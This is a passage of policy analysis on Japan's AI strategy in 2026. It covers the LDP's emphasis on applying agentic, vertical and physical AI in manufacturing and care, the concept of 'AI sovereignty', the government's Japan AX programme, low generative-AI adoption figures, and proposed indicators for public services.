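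The subcommittee had also become narrower and more practical about where Japan could win. It pointed to the know-how that people have built up in manufacturing, health care and long-term care. It also argued that Japan's social problems gave it both the need and the potential to lead in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks rather than only answer questions. Japan would compete through its use of AI, drawing on working knowledge of its factories and care homes that foreign companies lack, even if their general models are better.

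One of the paper's chapter headings describes a move from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", the LDP's own wording in the Japanese original. "Sovereign AI" usually refers to models and data centres that a country owns, while "AI sovereignty" suggests control over the AI a country relies on, including AI it did not build. The change fits the emphasis on use but does not solve the problem of dependence. If foreign firms supply the software that connects a company's data to its AI systems, they can gain leverage over Japanese industry even where the model is Japanese.

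The government has taken a similar direction. On 10 July 2026 Takaichi announced the "Japan AX" programme, short for AI transformation, and said it would begin with public administration. The Prime Minister's Office lists public and private investment in "vertical AI", built for a particular industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The plan still includes building AI, since Takaichi also called for a domestic development platform for physical AI. But the government is now concentrating on fields in which Japanese industry is already strong.

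Low adoption is a serious problem for this strategy. The Cabinet Office (2026) conceded in its AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, that people in Japan did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work. Investment lagged behind that of even some smaller economies, and the gap was growing every year. By autumn 2026, the rate of generative AI use was only 8.9% in health and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The LDP counts know-how in health and care among Japan's advantages.

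These figures show how far ordinary workplaces are from the party's goal, and that the places with the worst labour shortages are not necessarily the quickest to adopt AI. They don't prove that government use fails to spread, because the large trial of Gennai had been running for only a few months, and text-based generative AI is less useful to a driver or a carer than to an official.

The government's expert panel on AI strategy met on 26 October 2026 to consider what Japan should look like in 2030. Its secretariat gave the example of an administration that delivers support to people who need it without waiting for them to apply. Working groups are to discuss changes to the AI Promotion Act and develop indicators of progress. Useful indicators for public services would include how long people wait for decisions, how often officials correct those decisions and how many hours officials work.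 The agency's 2025 usage counts did not include any of these measures.
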